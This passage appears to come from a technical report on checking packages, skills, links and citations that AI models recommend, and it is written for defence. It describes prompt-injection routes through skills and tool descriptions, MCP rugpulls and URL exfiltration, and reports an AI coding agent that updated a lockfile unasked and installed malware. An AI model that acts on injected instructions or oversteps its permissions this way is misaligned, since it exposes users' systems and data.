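SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, so changing one letter gives an unrelated hash. To get past the check, an attacker would need a different file with the same hash, and there is no known practical way to make one.

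Suppose a reviewer had missed that postmark-mcp was an impostor and approved version 1.0.15. Pinning it would have worked as follows:

1. The reviewer downloads version 1.0.15 from npm and reads that copy, because the code on GitHub may differ.
2. The reviewer computes the file's hash and records it with the package's name and version.
3. The project stores these details in a *lockfile*, which lists the exact version and hash of every package the project installs, including those that other packages need.
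4. The installer follows the lockfile and stops if a downloaded file has a different hash.

When version 1.0.16 came out, this project would have kept installing 1.0.15. If someone had changed the version number in the lockfile but not the hash, the installation would have failed.

A lockfile does not protect against someone who is allowed to rewrite all of it. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an AI coding agent that decided to update a project's lockfile while the malicious LiteLLM release was available. The update downloaded and ran the malware, and the company noticed only because of unusual system load. It is safer to let agents propose changes to a lockfile but require a person to approve them.

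A version label can come to point to different code even if nobody edits the lockfile. On GitHub, a project marks its versions with tags, and anyone who controls the project can move them. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists an attack in which a re-published tag put malicious code into a popular GitHub Action, a ready-made step for automated builds. A commit hash identifies one exact state of the code and can't be moved.

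Coding agents rarely pin this way on their own. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave programming tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In all 60 runs that involved GitHub Actions, the agents wrote a movable tag such as actions/checkout@v4, although version 7.0.1 was out. It is safer to replace "v4" with a commit hash, here one beginning 3d3c42e, and add the version number as a comment.

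### What the hash leaves out

Snyk published the code of postmark-mcp, and it shows how much of a tool's behaviour lies outside the package's own hash.

| Part of the tool | Does the package's hash fix it? | What else the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The package's own code | Yes | Nothing more is needed to keep it the same |
| Five libraries it depends on | No | Fix their versions and hashes in a lockfile |
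| Postmark's online service | No | Limit the data and permissions the tool has |
| Email attachments it downloads when it runs | No | Restrict the addresses it can reach and scan each file |

The package lists its five libraries as version ranges. The range for zod, for example, is "^3.23.8", which accepts any later release below 4.0.0. The package's hash fixes that range, but not the release the installer chooses. The other two gaps remain even with a complete lockfile, because the tool must contact Postmark's servers to send email, and it downloads attachments from whatever addresses the agent gives it.

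Many skills have the same gap. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetch and process content from third parties, such as web pages and forum posts, so a prompt injection can reach the agent even if the skill hasn't changed.

A remote MCP server runs on someone else's computer, so the user has no file to hash. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out that the protocol does not require cryptographic proof of a server's identity or content. Trust depends instead on the server's address or its location on the user's computer. An attacker can modify a server that people already trust, which Errico and colleagues call a "rugpull".

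A partial remedy is to hash the names and descriptions of the server's tools and ask for a new approval whenever they change. This would catch new instructions in a description, but it would miss a server that behaves differently behind the same description, as in 52 of the 82 attacks that King and colleagues wrote for their tests. For remote tools, limiting access is therefore more dependable than checking hashes.

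### Waiting before accepting a new release

A project can't keep the same versions forever, because old ones accumulate known security flaws. A *waiting period*, often called a cooldown, makes an installer or update tool ignore any release younger than a set age. If a malicious release stays available for time *T* and the project waits for time *w*, the waiting period blocks the release when *T* < *w*.

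A wait of 12 hours would have blocked four of the five cases in the table of takeovers, and waits of three or seven days would have blocked the same four. The fifth case was postmark-mcp 1.0.16. With a seven-day wait, it would have become acceptable on 24 September, possibly a day before it disappeared. Only a wait of more than eight days would certainly have blocked it.

*Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) summarises a similar result that William Woodruff reached with a different list. In eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined, the malicious version was available for less than a week. By Woodruff's count, a 14-day wait would have blocked nine. Both lists are short and contain only attacks that somebody noticed.

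*On dependency cooldowns* (2025), a blog post, objects that most people were not waiting when these figures were collected. If users discover attacks mainly by falling victim to them, making everyone wait would only delay discovery. The objection is fair, but some detection does not depend on ordinary users. Koi's automated system flagged postmark-mcp when its behaviour changed, and in the PyPI incident, security scanners ran the malicious package within about an hour.

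Attackers could also write malware that stays inactive until the usual waiting period has passed. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against hidden backdoors of this kind, maintainer sabotage, or compromised build systems.

The main drawback of waiting is that security fixes can arrive late, so most tools exempt them. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's update service, has by default waited three days before proposing a new release, but it still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The exemption works only if somebody has published an advisory about the flaw, so an unannounced fix waits like any other release.

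There is little evidence for any exact waiting period, but three days seems a sensible starting point for established packages. Waiting seven days would not have stopped any more of the five attacks and would have delayed each unannounced fix by four more days. For a package as new as postmark-mcp, waiting two weeks makes more sense, because few people have examined it and the wait doesn't delay fixes for a project that doesn't use it yet.

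Before the default changed, few projects had set a waiting period. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 had set a waiting period, most commonly seven days, and none had abandoned it entirely. Some exempted security-critical packages, such as cryptographic libraries, so that fixes would arrive quickly. Of the 75 projects that adopted a waiting period purely for security, 43 did so in response to a warning from an automated checking tool, which suggests that prompts and defaults matter a great deal.

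A waiting period set only in Dependabot doesn't stop a developer or an AI agent from running an install command and getting a release that is ten minutes old, so the installer needs the same setting. Nesbitt also found that, for GitHub Actions, Dependabot measured a release's age from the date of the underlying code change, so code written 100 days ago but released yesterday would pass a seven-day wait.

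A waiting period for new releases can also conflict with tools that require the newest version. Without help, the agents that Sharma and colleagues tested specified an outdated version in 29% of runs with Claude and 39% with DeepSeek. Their tool, YUL, blocks any version that excludes the latest release and recommends that release instead. This corrected more than nine in ten of the outdated choices. But during the three hours when a malicious version of axios was the latest, YUL would have blocked the previous, safe version and recommended the malicious one. YUL could avoid this by recommending the newest release that has passed the waiting period.

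The agents' own memory is a poor substitute for such a tool. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs with YUL, DeepSeek treated the tool's correct advice as a possible prompt injection, in one case on the premise that version 7 did not exist.

### Renewing the approval

Once a release has passed the waiting period, the reviewer can compare it with the approved version instead of rereading all of it. Snyk found only one notable change between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 of postmark-mcp, a few words that added the outside email address. A reviewer comparing the two would have had good reason to ask why an email tool needed it. In the axios attack, a comparison would have shown the new dependency.

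A new version should always need a new approval. So should a change of owner, an added dependency, a new web address in the code or a request for more permissions, even if the version number stays the same.

To make the comparison, the reviewer needs a copy of the approved version. Companies can keep approved files in a private registry and install from there. This also protects them if the owner deletes the package. Koi says the developer of postmark-mcp deleted it after Koi asked for an explanation. For a web page, the reviewer can save an archived copy and note the date they read it.

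### Retracted papers and changed web pages

Unlike a package, a published article usually keeps the same text, but the journal may later retract it. A citation that was sound when written can then mislead readers.

Authors who cite a retracted paper seldom mention the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), Hsiao and Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of them (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing authors had probably finished writing before the retraction, so carelessness does not explain all of the omissions. But Hsiao and Schneider also found that retraction had not changed the way people cited the papers.

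Researchers may keep citing a retracted paper for years without mentioning the retraction. Schneider, Ye and colleagues followed the citations of one clinical trial for 11 years after its journal retracted it in 2008 for falsified data. Of the 112 later citations they could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction.

A retraction notice has to pass through several systems to reach an author. The publisher posts the notice and should also update the article's record at Crossref. Crossref acquired Retraction Watch's database of retractions in 2023 and made it free to use, which helps when a publisher has not updated the record. Reference managers can then warn their users. Zotero, for example, checks the references in a user's library against the database. The warning may not appear if a reference has no DOI or other identifier, and someone working from a PDF saved outside the library will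 not see it.

AI models do not reliably flag retracted papers. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had serious known problems. They ran each assessment 30 times, and none of the 6,510 results mentioned a retraction or the relevant problems. GPT-4o mini is a small model, and newer ones that search the web may do better. The study also did not measure how often the model would cite such papers. Instead of relying on the model, a reviewer can look up each DOI in a retraction database.

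Web pages are less stable than articles. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein et al., 2014) estimated that one in five science articles contained web references that no longer led to the cited content or to a suitable archived copy. Among articles that cited web pages, the share was about seven in ten.

A changed page is harder to notice than a dead link. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones and colleagues, 2016) compared cited pages with archived copies from around the time of citation and found that the content had changed for more than three-quarters of the references. Not every change would have affected the passage the citing author relied on, but a reader who sees only the current page can't tell whether it did. In the extreme case, a journal's domain lapses and the whole site may then belong to someone else.

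### Recalling an approved target

A pin protects a project from later changes, but it also preserves any harm already in the pinned version. If a company pinned postmark-mcp 1.0.16 on 18 September, its installed copy would have kept sending out emails after npm stopped offering the package, even with a correct hash and a complete lockfile. A saved PDF of an article likewise stays the same after the article is retracted.

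Pinned items therefore need a recall channel, a way for later warnings to reach everyone who uses them. A company has to record what it approved, which version, and where it is used. A script can then check that record daily against OSV for packages and the retraction database for articles. Somebody also needs the authority to block and remove an item. For postmark-mcp, such a script could have raised an alarm on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version appeared. Snyk advises affected users to replace any passwords or keys that passed through the tool, because uninstalling it does not undo the theft.

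A recall sometimes has to override the waiting period. Hex, the package manager for the programming language Elixir, automatically lifts the wait if a project's locked version has a security advisory, so that the project can move to a newer release at once.

Warnings can be missing as well as late. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that security advisories did not cover all the packages in the campaign that Arghire describes. An expiry date on each approval helps in such cases because it forces a new check even if nobody has reported a problem. The date can be earlier for tools that read email or handle money, and later for a small library with no network access.

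## Deciding what to allow and measuring the errors

By this stage, a reviewer may have half a dozen results for one recommendation, and they can conflict. A scanner may flag a package whose owner is genuine, or find nothing wrong with a package whose owner nobody can identify. The reviewer can allow the target, block it, or hold it until a person has looked into it, depending on which checks it passed and what it could do if it were bad.

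### Allow, hold or block

The more harm a target could do, the more evidence a reviewer should require before allowing it. A web address or remote tool can receive data, such as a password or a customer list, and a package or skill that runs code can usually steal data too.

| What a bad target could do | Allow if | Hold if | Block if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislead a reader (articles, web pages) | The work exists, comes from its real publisher and supports the claim | No database has it, or only other papers' reference lists mention it | A person has confirmed that it is invented or comes from a hijacked journal |
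| Receive data (web addresses, remote tools) | The organisation's own site names the address, and the request sends only what the task needs | The domain is new or unfamiliar | A blocklist has it, or it asks for a secret that an honest service would not need |
| Run code (packages, skills) | The genuine project names it, and this exact version has passed the scans and the waiting period | A scanner raised a warning, or the version, owner or dependencies have changed | It does not exist, it impersonates another project, or it has a malware record |

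Passing one check does not cancel a failure on another, because the checks cover different things. For example, a malware match still counts even if the origin is verified. A failed lookup should count as a hold, and every hold needs a deadline. If nobody has decided by then, code should stay blocked, while an article can go through labeled as unconfirmed.

The first row of the table assumes that a person does the reading. The programmer Simon Willison warns that an AI system has a serious security hole if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. A web page can contain instructions for such a system to send the data out, so even a page the system only reads belongs in the second row.

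ClawHub's verdicts of clean, suspicious and malicious roughly match the three decisions. Koc and colleagues describe "suspicious" as a reason to review a skill before trusting it, not as an accusation. One skill with this verdict controls Roku television devices and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It does what it promises, but it does not clearly disclose that it can also take commands through the messaging service Telegram, and it has no clear limits on who can send them. Blocking the skill would punish an honest developer, but a reviewer who allowed it without mentioning these problems would hide a real risk.

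Holding every suspicious skill for review would create a lot of work. ClawHub rated 25,504 skills suspicious, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 4,250 hours. In practice, much of the work falls to the person who wants to install the skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a narrower rule, that marketplaces block skills with critical findings until someone has reviewed them. Their scanner raised critical findings on 534 skills, which would take about 89 hours to review at the same pace.

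A hold also works better if the person sees what they are deciding about. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, a feature that detects when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. Safe Url either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. Users can decide whether a website should have their home address much more easily than they can judge a general warning about an unfamiliar link.

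### Approved lists and blocklists

A blocklist allows everything except known bad targets, so it misses bad targets that nobody has reported. An approved list blocks everything except known good targets, so it stops new scams but also blocks good targets that nobody has added yet. Blocklists therefore tend to have low recall and few false alarms, while approved lists tend to have high recall and many false alarms.

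Approved lists work well for packages in a company's software, where developers use a limited number and each one can run code. They work less well for web browsing. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why OpenAI did not rely on a list of trusted sites. People visit far more sites than such a list could cover, and frequent warnings can teach them to click through without thinking. Many trusted sites also redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can use a trusted address to send people to a malicious one.

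Checking every redirect target solves the last problem. Docker documents a tool that fetches web pages for agents and does this check if the owner has set up an approved list or a blocklist.

An allowlist entry can also cover more than the reviewer intended. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, documentation that covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, an entry for a domain automatically includes its subdomains. Approving google.com would therefore also approve Google Sites, where Netcraft found the fake Wells Fargo page. A developer can avoid this by approving a single subdomain or a path within a site. Anthropic also warns that a domain spelled with a Cyrillic "а" can look identical to amazon.com. A person could therefore approve the wrong domain, or block one and miss the other. Writing entries only in plain Latin characters makes this easier to avoid.

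### When to run the check

A check can run when the model writes the recommendation, when someone opens the link, or when software installs the target.

The earliest check can stop a bad pointer before it reaches the user. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Gemini checks links against Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a listed link, Gemini replaces the link with "suspicious link removed". It also asks users to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. The link check catches only listed sites, and Safe Browsing missed the bitcoin-mixing address in Chen and colleagues' audit. The result can also go out of date if somebody later registers a domain that the model invented.

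OpenAI and Anthropic both document checks that run when an agent opens a link. The checks are mainly meant to prevent leaks, because a URL can carry data as well as a destination. An attacker's page might cause an agent to load a URL on the attacker's site with the user's email address added to the end. The attacker can then read the email address in the server's logs.

OpenAI lets an agent load an address automatically only if the exact address already appears in an independent index of the public web. The crawler that builds this index has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has seen is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. If the address is not in the index, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before opening any link to a website that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated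 links*.

Anthropic checks addresses against the conversation instead of an index. Claude's fetch tool can open an address only if it came from the user, an earlier search or fetch, or a tool the developer runs. This stops the tool from opening addresses that Claude made up, but Claude can still write one in an answer for the user to click.

Neither rule shows that a site is trustworthy, as OpenAI itself acknowledges. The fake API in the wallet theft had public documentation, which a web crawler could have indexed and a search could have returned. The theft happened when a script ran on the victim's computer, where neither company's check applies.

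Checks at installation cover that last step for packages. The installer has the exact file, so it can compare the hash, apply the waiting period and look for malware records, whether a model or a person typed the command. Registries can act earlier. ClawHub scans each skill and gives it a verdict before listing it. PyPI and npm remove malware they learn about, but they don't require such a review before publication.

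A company can run a quick check when the model writes its recommendation and repeat it when the target is used. If it can run only one check, the later one is better because less can change afterwards.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Whether a flag should lead to a block or a hold depends on how often flags are right. This depends on the detector's recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*, and also on the share *π* of all targets that are harmful:

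share of flags that are right = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

ClawHub rated 206 of 67,453 skills malicious. Suppose those verdicts are correct and a detector has 90% recall and a 3% false alarm rate. It would flag about 185 of the 206 malicious skills and about 2,017 of the 67,247 others, so only 8% of its flags would be right. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 67 harmless skills, and 73% of its flags would be right. Raising recall to 100% while keeping the 3% false alarm rate would increase the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%.

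The share of harmful skills is uncertain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed that 76 of 3,984 skills were malicious, while Koc and colleagues mention an audit in which Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857.

| Count of malicious skills | Share malicious | Flags that are right, 3% false alarms | Flags that are right, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's automated verdicts | 0.3% | 8% | 73% |
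| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' confirmed cases | 1.9% | 37% | 95% |
| Koi's audit | 11.9% | 80% | 99% |

The counts show that the same detector can be mostly right during a wave of malicious uploads and mostly wrong after the marketplace has removed them. They don't show a trend, because they cover different dates and use different definitions.

The 90% and 3% come from Snyk's test of its scanner. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that the scanner's critical-level detectors had 90% to 100% recall on the confirmed malicious skills and no false alarms on the 100 most used skills on skills.sh.

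The true false-alarm rate can be above zero even when 100 skills produce no false alarms. If the true rate were *f*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent skills would be (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 100 skills, a true rate above 3% would have produced at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time, so 3% is a fair upper bound. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless skills with no false alarms.

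The bound applies only to skills like the ones in the test, and popular skills are probably cleaner than most. On ClawHub, 534 skills had critical findings, including the 76 confirmed cases. The other 458 are a mixture of false alarms and malicious skills that nobody had time to confirm. If all 458 were false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be 11.7%, and only about 2% of flags in the ClawHub example would be right. The true rate must be below 11.7%, but it could easily be above 3%.

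The recall figure is weaker still, because the researchers found the 76 malicious skills by checking ones their detectors had flagged. A skill that every detector missed could not have entered the test. The separate detectors scored 91% for prompt injection and 100% for both malicious code and suspicious downloads, but these figures measure how often each detector fires on skills that at least one of them had already caught. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the results hold only for their hand-picked test set and that running the detectors does not guarantee security.

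### Turning the error rates into a decision

With these rates, a company can compare the costs of the three decisions. Suppose a target has a chance *p* of being harmful, a harmful one costs *H* if allowed, blocking a good one costs *C*, and having a person review it costs *R*. If the person always reaches the right answer, the expected costs are:

- allow: *pH*
- block: (1 − *p*)*C*
- hold: *R*.

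The best decision has the lowest average cost. Suppose a malicious skill does $50,000 of damage, losing a good one costs $100, and a review costs $20. At the first set of rates, a flagged skill has an 8.4% chance of being malicious. Allowing it costs $4,200 on average, blocking it costs about $92, and holding it for review costs $20, so the company should hold it. An unflagged skill has about a 0.03% chance of being malicious, so allowing it costs $16 on average, slightly less than a review.

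If the detector's real recall were 60% instead of 90%, the average cost of allowing an unflagged skill would rise to $63. It would then be worth reviewing every skill, flagged or not, and the detector would save no reviews. The decision to trust unflagged skills therefore depends on the circular recall figure.

For a web page that a person only reads, the damage might be $50. If a check flagged the page and the flag had the same 8.4% chance of being right, allowing the page would cost about $4 on average, so a warning would be enough. All of these amounts are invented, but a company can use its own.

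### Testing a monitor

When harmful targets are so uncommon, a company can rarely measure its monitor's recall by having people inspect a random sample of unflagged targets. In the ClawHub example, the detector misses 21 malicious skills among about 65,000 unflagged ones, so a person who opened 1,000 of the unflagged skills would probably find no malicious ones.

Planting targets known to be bad is more practical. The company can put imitation malware in a private registry, register a lookalike of its own domain, or insert an invented reference into a draft. The planted packages should do something harmless but detectable, such as contacting a test server. They should never go on a public registry, where outsiders could install them, as happened in the PyPI incident. The company also needs to test the monitor on a larger set of harmless targets, because false alarms can only occur on those.

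The rule of three also applies to misses, so a monitor that catches all of 30 planted targets could still have a true miss rate as high as 10%. *Names Can Hurt* recommends using about 30 hallucinated names per model to compare models. Its own tests had as few as two, and with two names the uncertainty range covered every possible score, from 0 to 1.

A classifier must also be tested on names that weren't in its training data. That paper trained a separate classifier on each of seven models' package names and tested it on the other models' names. But 210 of the 464 distinct names appeared in the data for at least two models. In these cross-model tests, 72.9% of the test entries had names that were also in the classifier's training data, so it could score well by memorizing them. The paper fixed this by splitting the 464 names into training and test groups, so that no name appeared in both.

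Separating skills by name may not be enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found one publisher who had used a program to create more than 40 malicious skills with the same pattern. They also counted copies under new names or accounts as separate cases. A monitor trained on one of these skills would easily recognise the others. A fair test keeps everything from one publisher or campaign in either the training set or the test set.

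The test should cover the whole process, including how the monitor finds the pointers. The first version of the detector in *Names Can Hurt* reached no decision on 79% of 70 requests, often because it had mistaken ordinary words in the surrounding text, such as "github" and "python", for packages. After the researchers limited it to code and added a table of import names, it reached no decision on 28.7% of 300 requests. The two sets of requests only partly overlapped, but most of the drop probably came from better extraction and name matching, not from better assessment of packages. In a trial of the tool, one participant noticed that it mistook "and" in a list of packages for a package name.

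Lookups should be live, because checking against an old package list makes new packages look invented, as happened in the first analysis of Churilov's data. A live test is harder to repeat, so the tester should save each response with its date.

Easy and hard cases need separate scores. The detector abstained on none of the 20 data-engineering requests but on 73% of the 30 requests in the hardest group, which the researchers had written to induce the model to invent packages. The overall rate of 28.7% depends mostly on how many requests of each kind they included.

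When checks disagree about a real target, people have to decide. Koc and colleagues propose that human reviewers concentrate on disputed skills and record separate judgements on matters such as each skill's stated purpose, its permissions and where it sends data. They would also publish how often the reviewers disagree. The reviewers should not see the monitor's verdict first, or they may just agree with it. Their results cannot be used to estimate the error rate for ordinary cases if the sample is made up mostly of disputed ones.

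A company that uses two monitors should check whether they miss the same items. Suppose each misses 10 of 100 planted targets. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about one target will get past both. If they miss the same 10, the second monitor adds no protection but can still add false alarms. Similar models are likely to share mistakes, so *Names Can Hurt* recommends pairing models from different families. Planted targets make it easy to check whether this helps.

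### What one invented reference says about a paper

An editor who confirms that a reference is invented has to decide whether to remove it or reject the whole paper. Academic conferences have disagreed about this since GPTZero published its list of invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS.

The NeurIPS board took the lenient view in a statement quoted by Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The board wrote that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference, which would not affect the research.

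In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica accepts that such accidents happen. Shortly before a deadline, a friend asked a model to fix the formatting of a list of correct references, and the model added a paper that did not exist, with the friend as one of its authors. But Jessica argues that conferences should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result, since both give the reader false evidence. Machine learning researchers know that models make things up, so in Jessica's view those who do not check have decided that accuracy is not a priority, and if conferences excuse them, others will take the same chance. Jessica cares less about what happens to the 2025 papers than about a clear rule for future ones.

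The comparison with experimental results is convincing when a paper's argument depends on the reference, but less so when the reference supports a remark everyone already accepts. One reader of the post suggested judging each case by the kind of statement the reference supports.

ACL, a computational linguistics conference, took the strict approach in 2026 and rejected more than 100 accepted papers after final checks found that they cited works that did not exist. An automated system flagged the references, and senior organisers confirmed each one before rejecting the papers. They argued that a citation is a formal claim about how two works are related, that authors are responsible for checking it, and that invented references spread once they are in print. They regretted the rejections because the papers had passed peer review and some authors had probably made travel plans. The authors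 can resubmit through the normal process. ACL notes that reviewers had already caught many invented references at an earlier stage.

NeurIPS has since made its written policy stricter. Its 2026 handbook classifies hallucinated citations as a violation of its Code of Conduct and makes authors responsible for everything their tools produce (NeurIPS, 2026).

arXiv punishes the authors as well as the paper. In May 2026, it announced one-year bans for submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody had checked a model's output, such as invented references or leftover comments from the model. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computing section, explained in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that in such a case "we can't trust anything in the paper". After the ban, authors may have to get papers through peer review before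 posting them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this restriction typically ends after three such papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, unless someone added them without their consent.

Abalkina supports the ban because it mainly targets companies that sell fake papers and lets authors appeal. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce it. Thousands of its submissions each year may contain invented references, and staff would have to judge every case and answer every appeal. If they punish only a few, most careless authors will have little to fear.

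The harshest penalties may be those of the Chinese journal 科学技术与工程 (Science Technology and Engineering), reported by 岳 (2026) in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*. If a published paper contains fabricated references, the journal will retract it and refuse work from all its authors for three to five years, or permanently. The rule also covers real references that authors deliberately misrepresent and works they list without having read, both of which are much harder to prove than an invented title.

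Severe penalties require strong evidence, and an automated flag alone is rarely strong enough. ICLR 2026 used detectors of AI-written text only to choose papers for a closer look, and acted only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence such as an invented reference. The position paper track at NeurIPS relied more on its detector. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 submissions (18.4%) for breaking its rules on AI use and ask authors to show that people had done substantial work on another 123. The organisers had tested the detector for false alarms beforehand, and a false alarm rate of 1% would account for at most about 10 of these 301 submissions. But a rejected author would find it harder to disprove a claim about writing style than a claim that a reference was invented, which anyone can check by searching for the paper.

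Spinellis (2026), in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, thinks the dispute overlooks a more basic problem, which is that many references are there only to make a paper look scholarly. One colleague had called invented references "very much typos". Spinellis would have conferences ask for fewer references, each tied to a claim, and replace long reviews of earlier work with a saved record of the literature search. Papers could also include the official details for each DOI, so that a program could compare them with the registry. Spinellis points out that this would catch invented works but not real ones that fail to support the claim. Having fewer references would give reviewers more time to check for that.

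Part of the disagreement comes from mixing two questions. One is whether an invented reference is evidence of other problems, and to some extent it is. Most of the invented references in İlter's audit came from two papers, so finding one makes it more likely that there are more in the same paper. According to Goldman, GPTZero's chief executive estimated that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or relied heavily on AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* also found that invented references were more common in manuscripts with signs of AI-assisted writing. These findings don't show how often the papers' results are wrong. Suppose 5% of papers have a serious error in their results, and those papers are four times as likely as the others to contain an invented reference. Finding one would then raise the chance of a serious error from 5% to about 17%. That justifies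 a closer look, but about five in six papers with an invented reference would still have sound results.

Penalizing invented references can make sense even if a paper's results are sound, because it gives authors a reason to check their references. A reasonable policy would let authors correct a garbled reference to a real paper, but suspend a paper with an invented one until they had verified the entire list. It would reject papers with several invented references, or with one that supports a central claim.

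For AI recommendations, only the first question matters, because rejecting one answer does not make the model's next answer more reliable. If one package in an answer is invented, the reviewer should hold the whole answer and look up every other name in it. Each lookup takes a few seconds. The rest of the code may be fine, but any replacement the model offers for the invented package needs the same checks.
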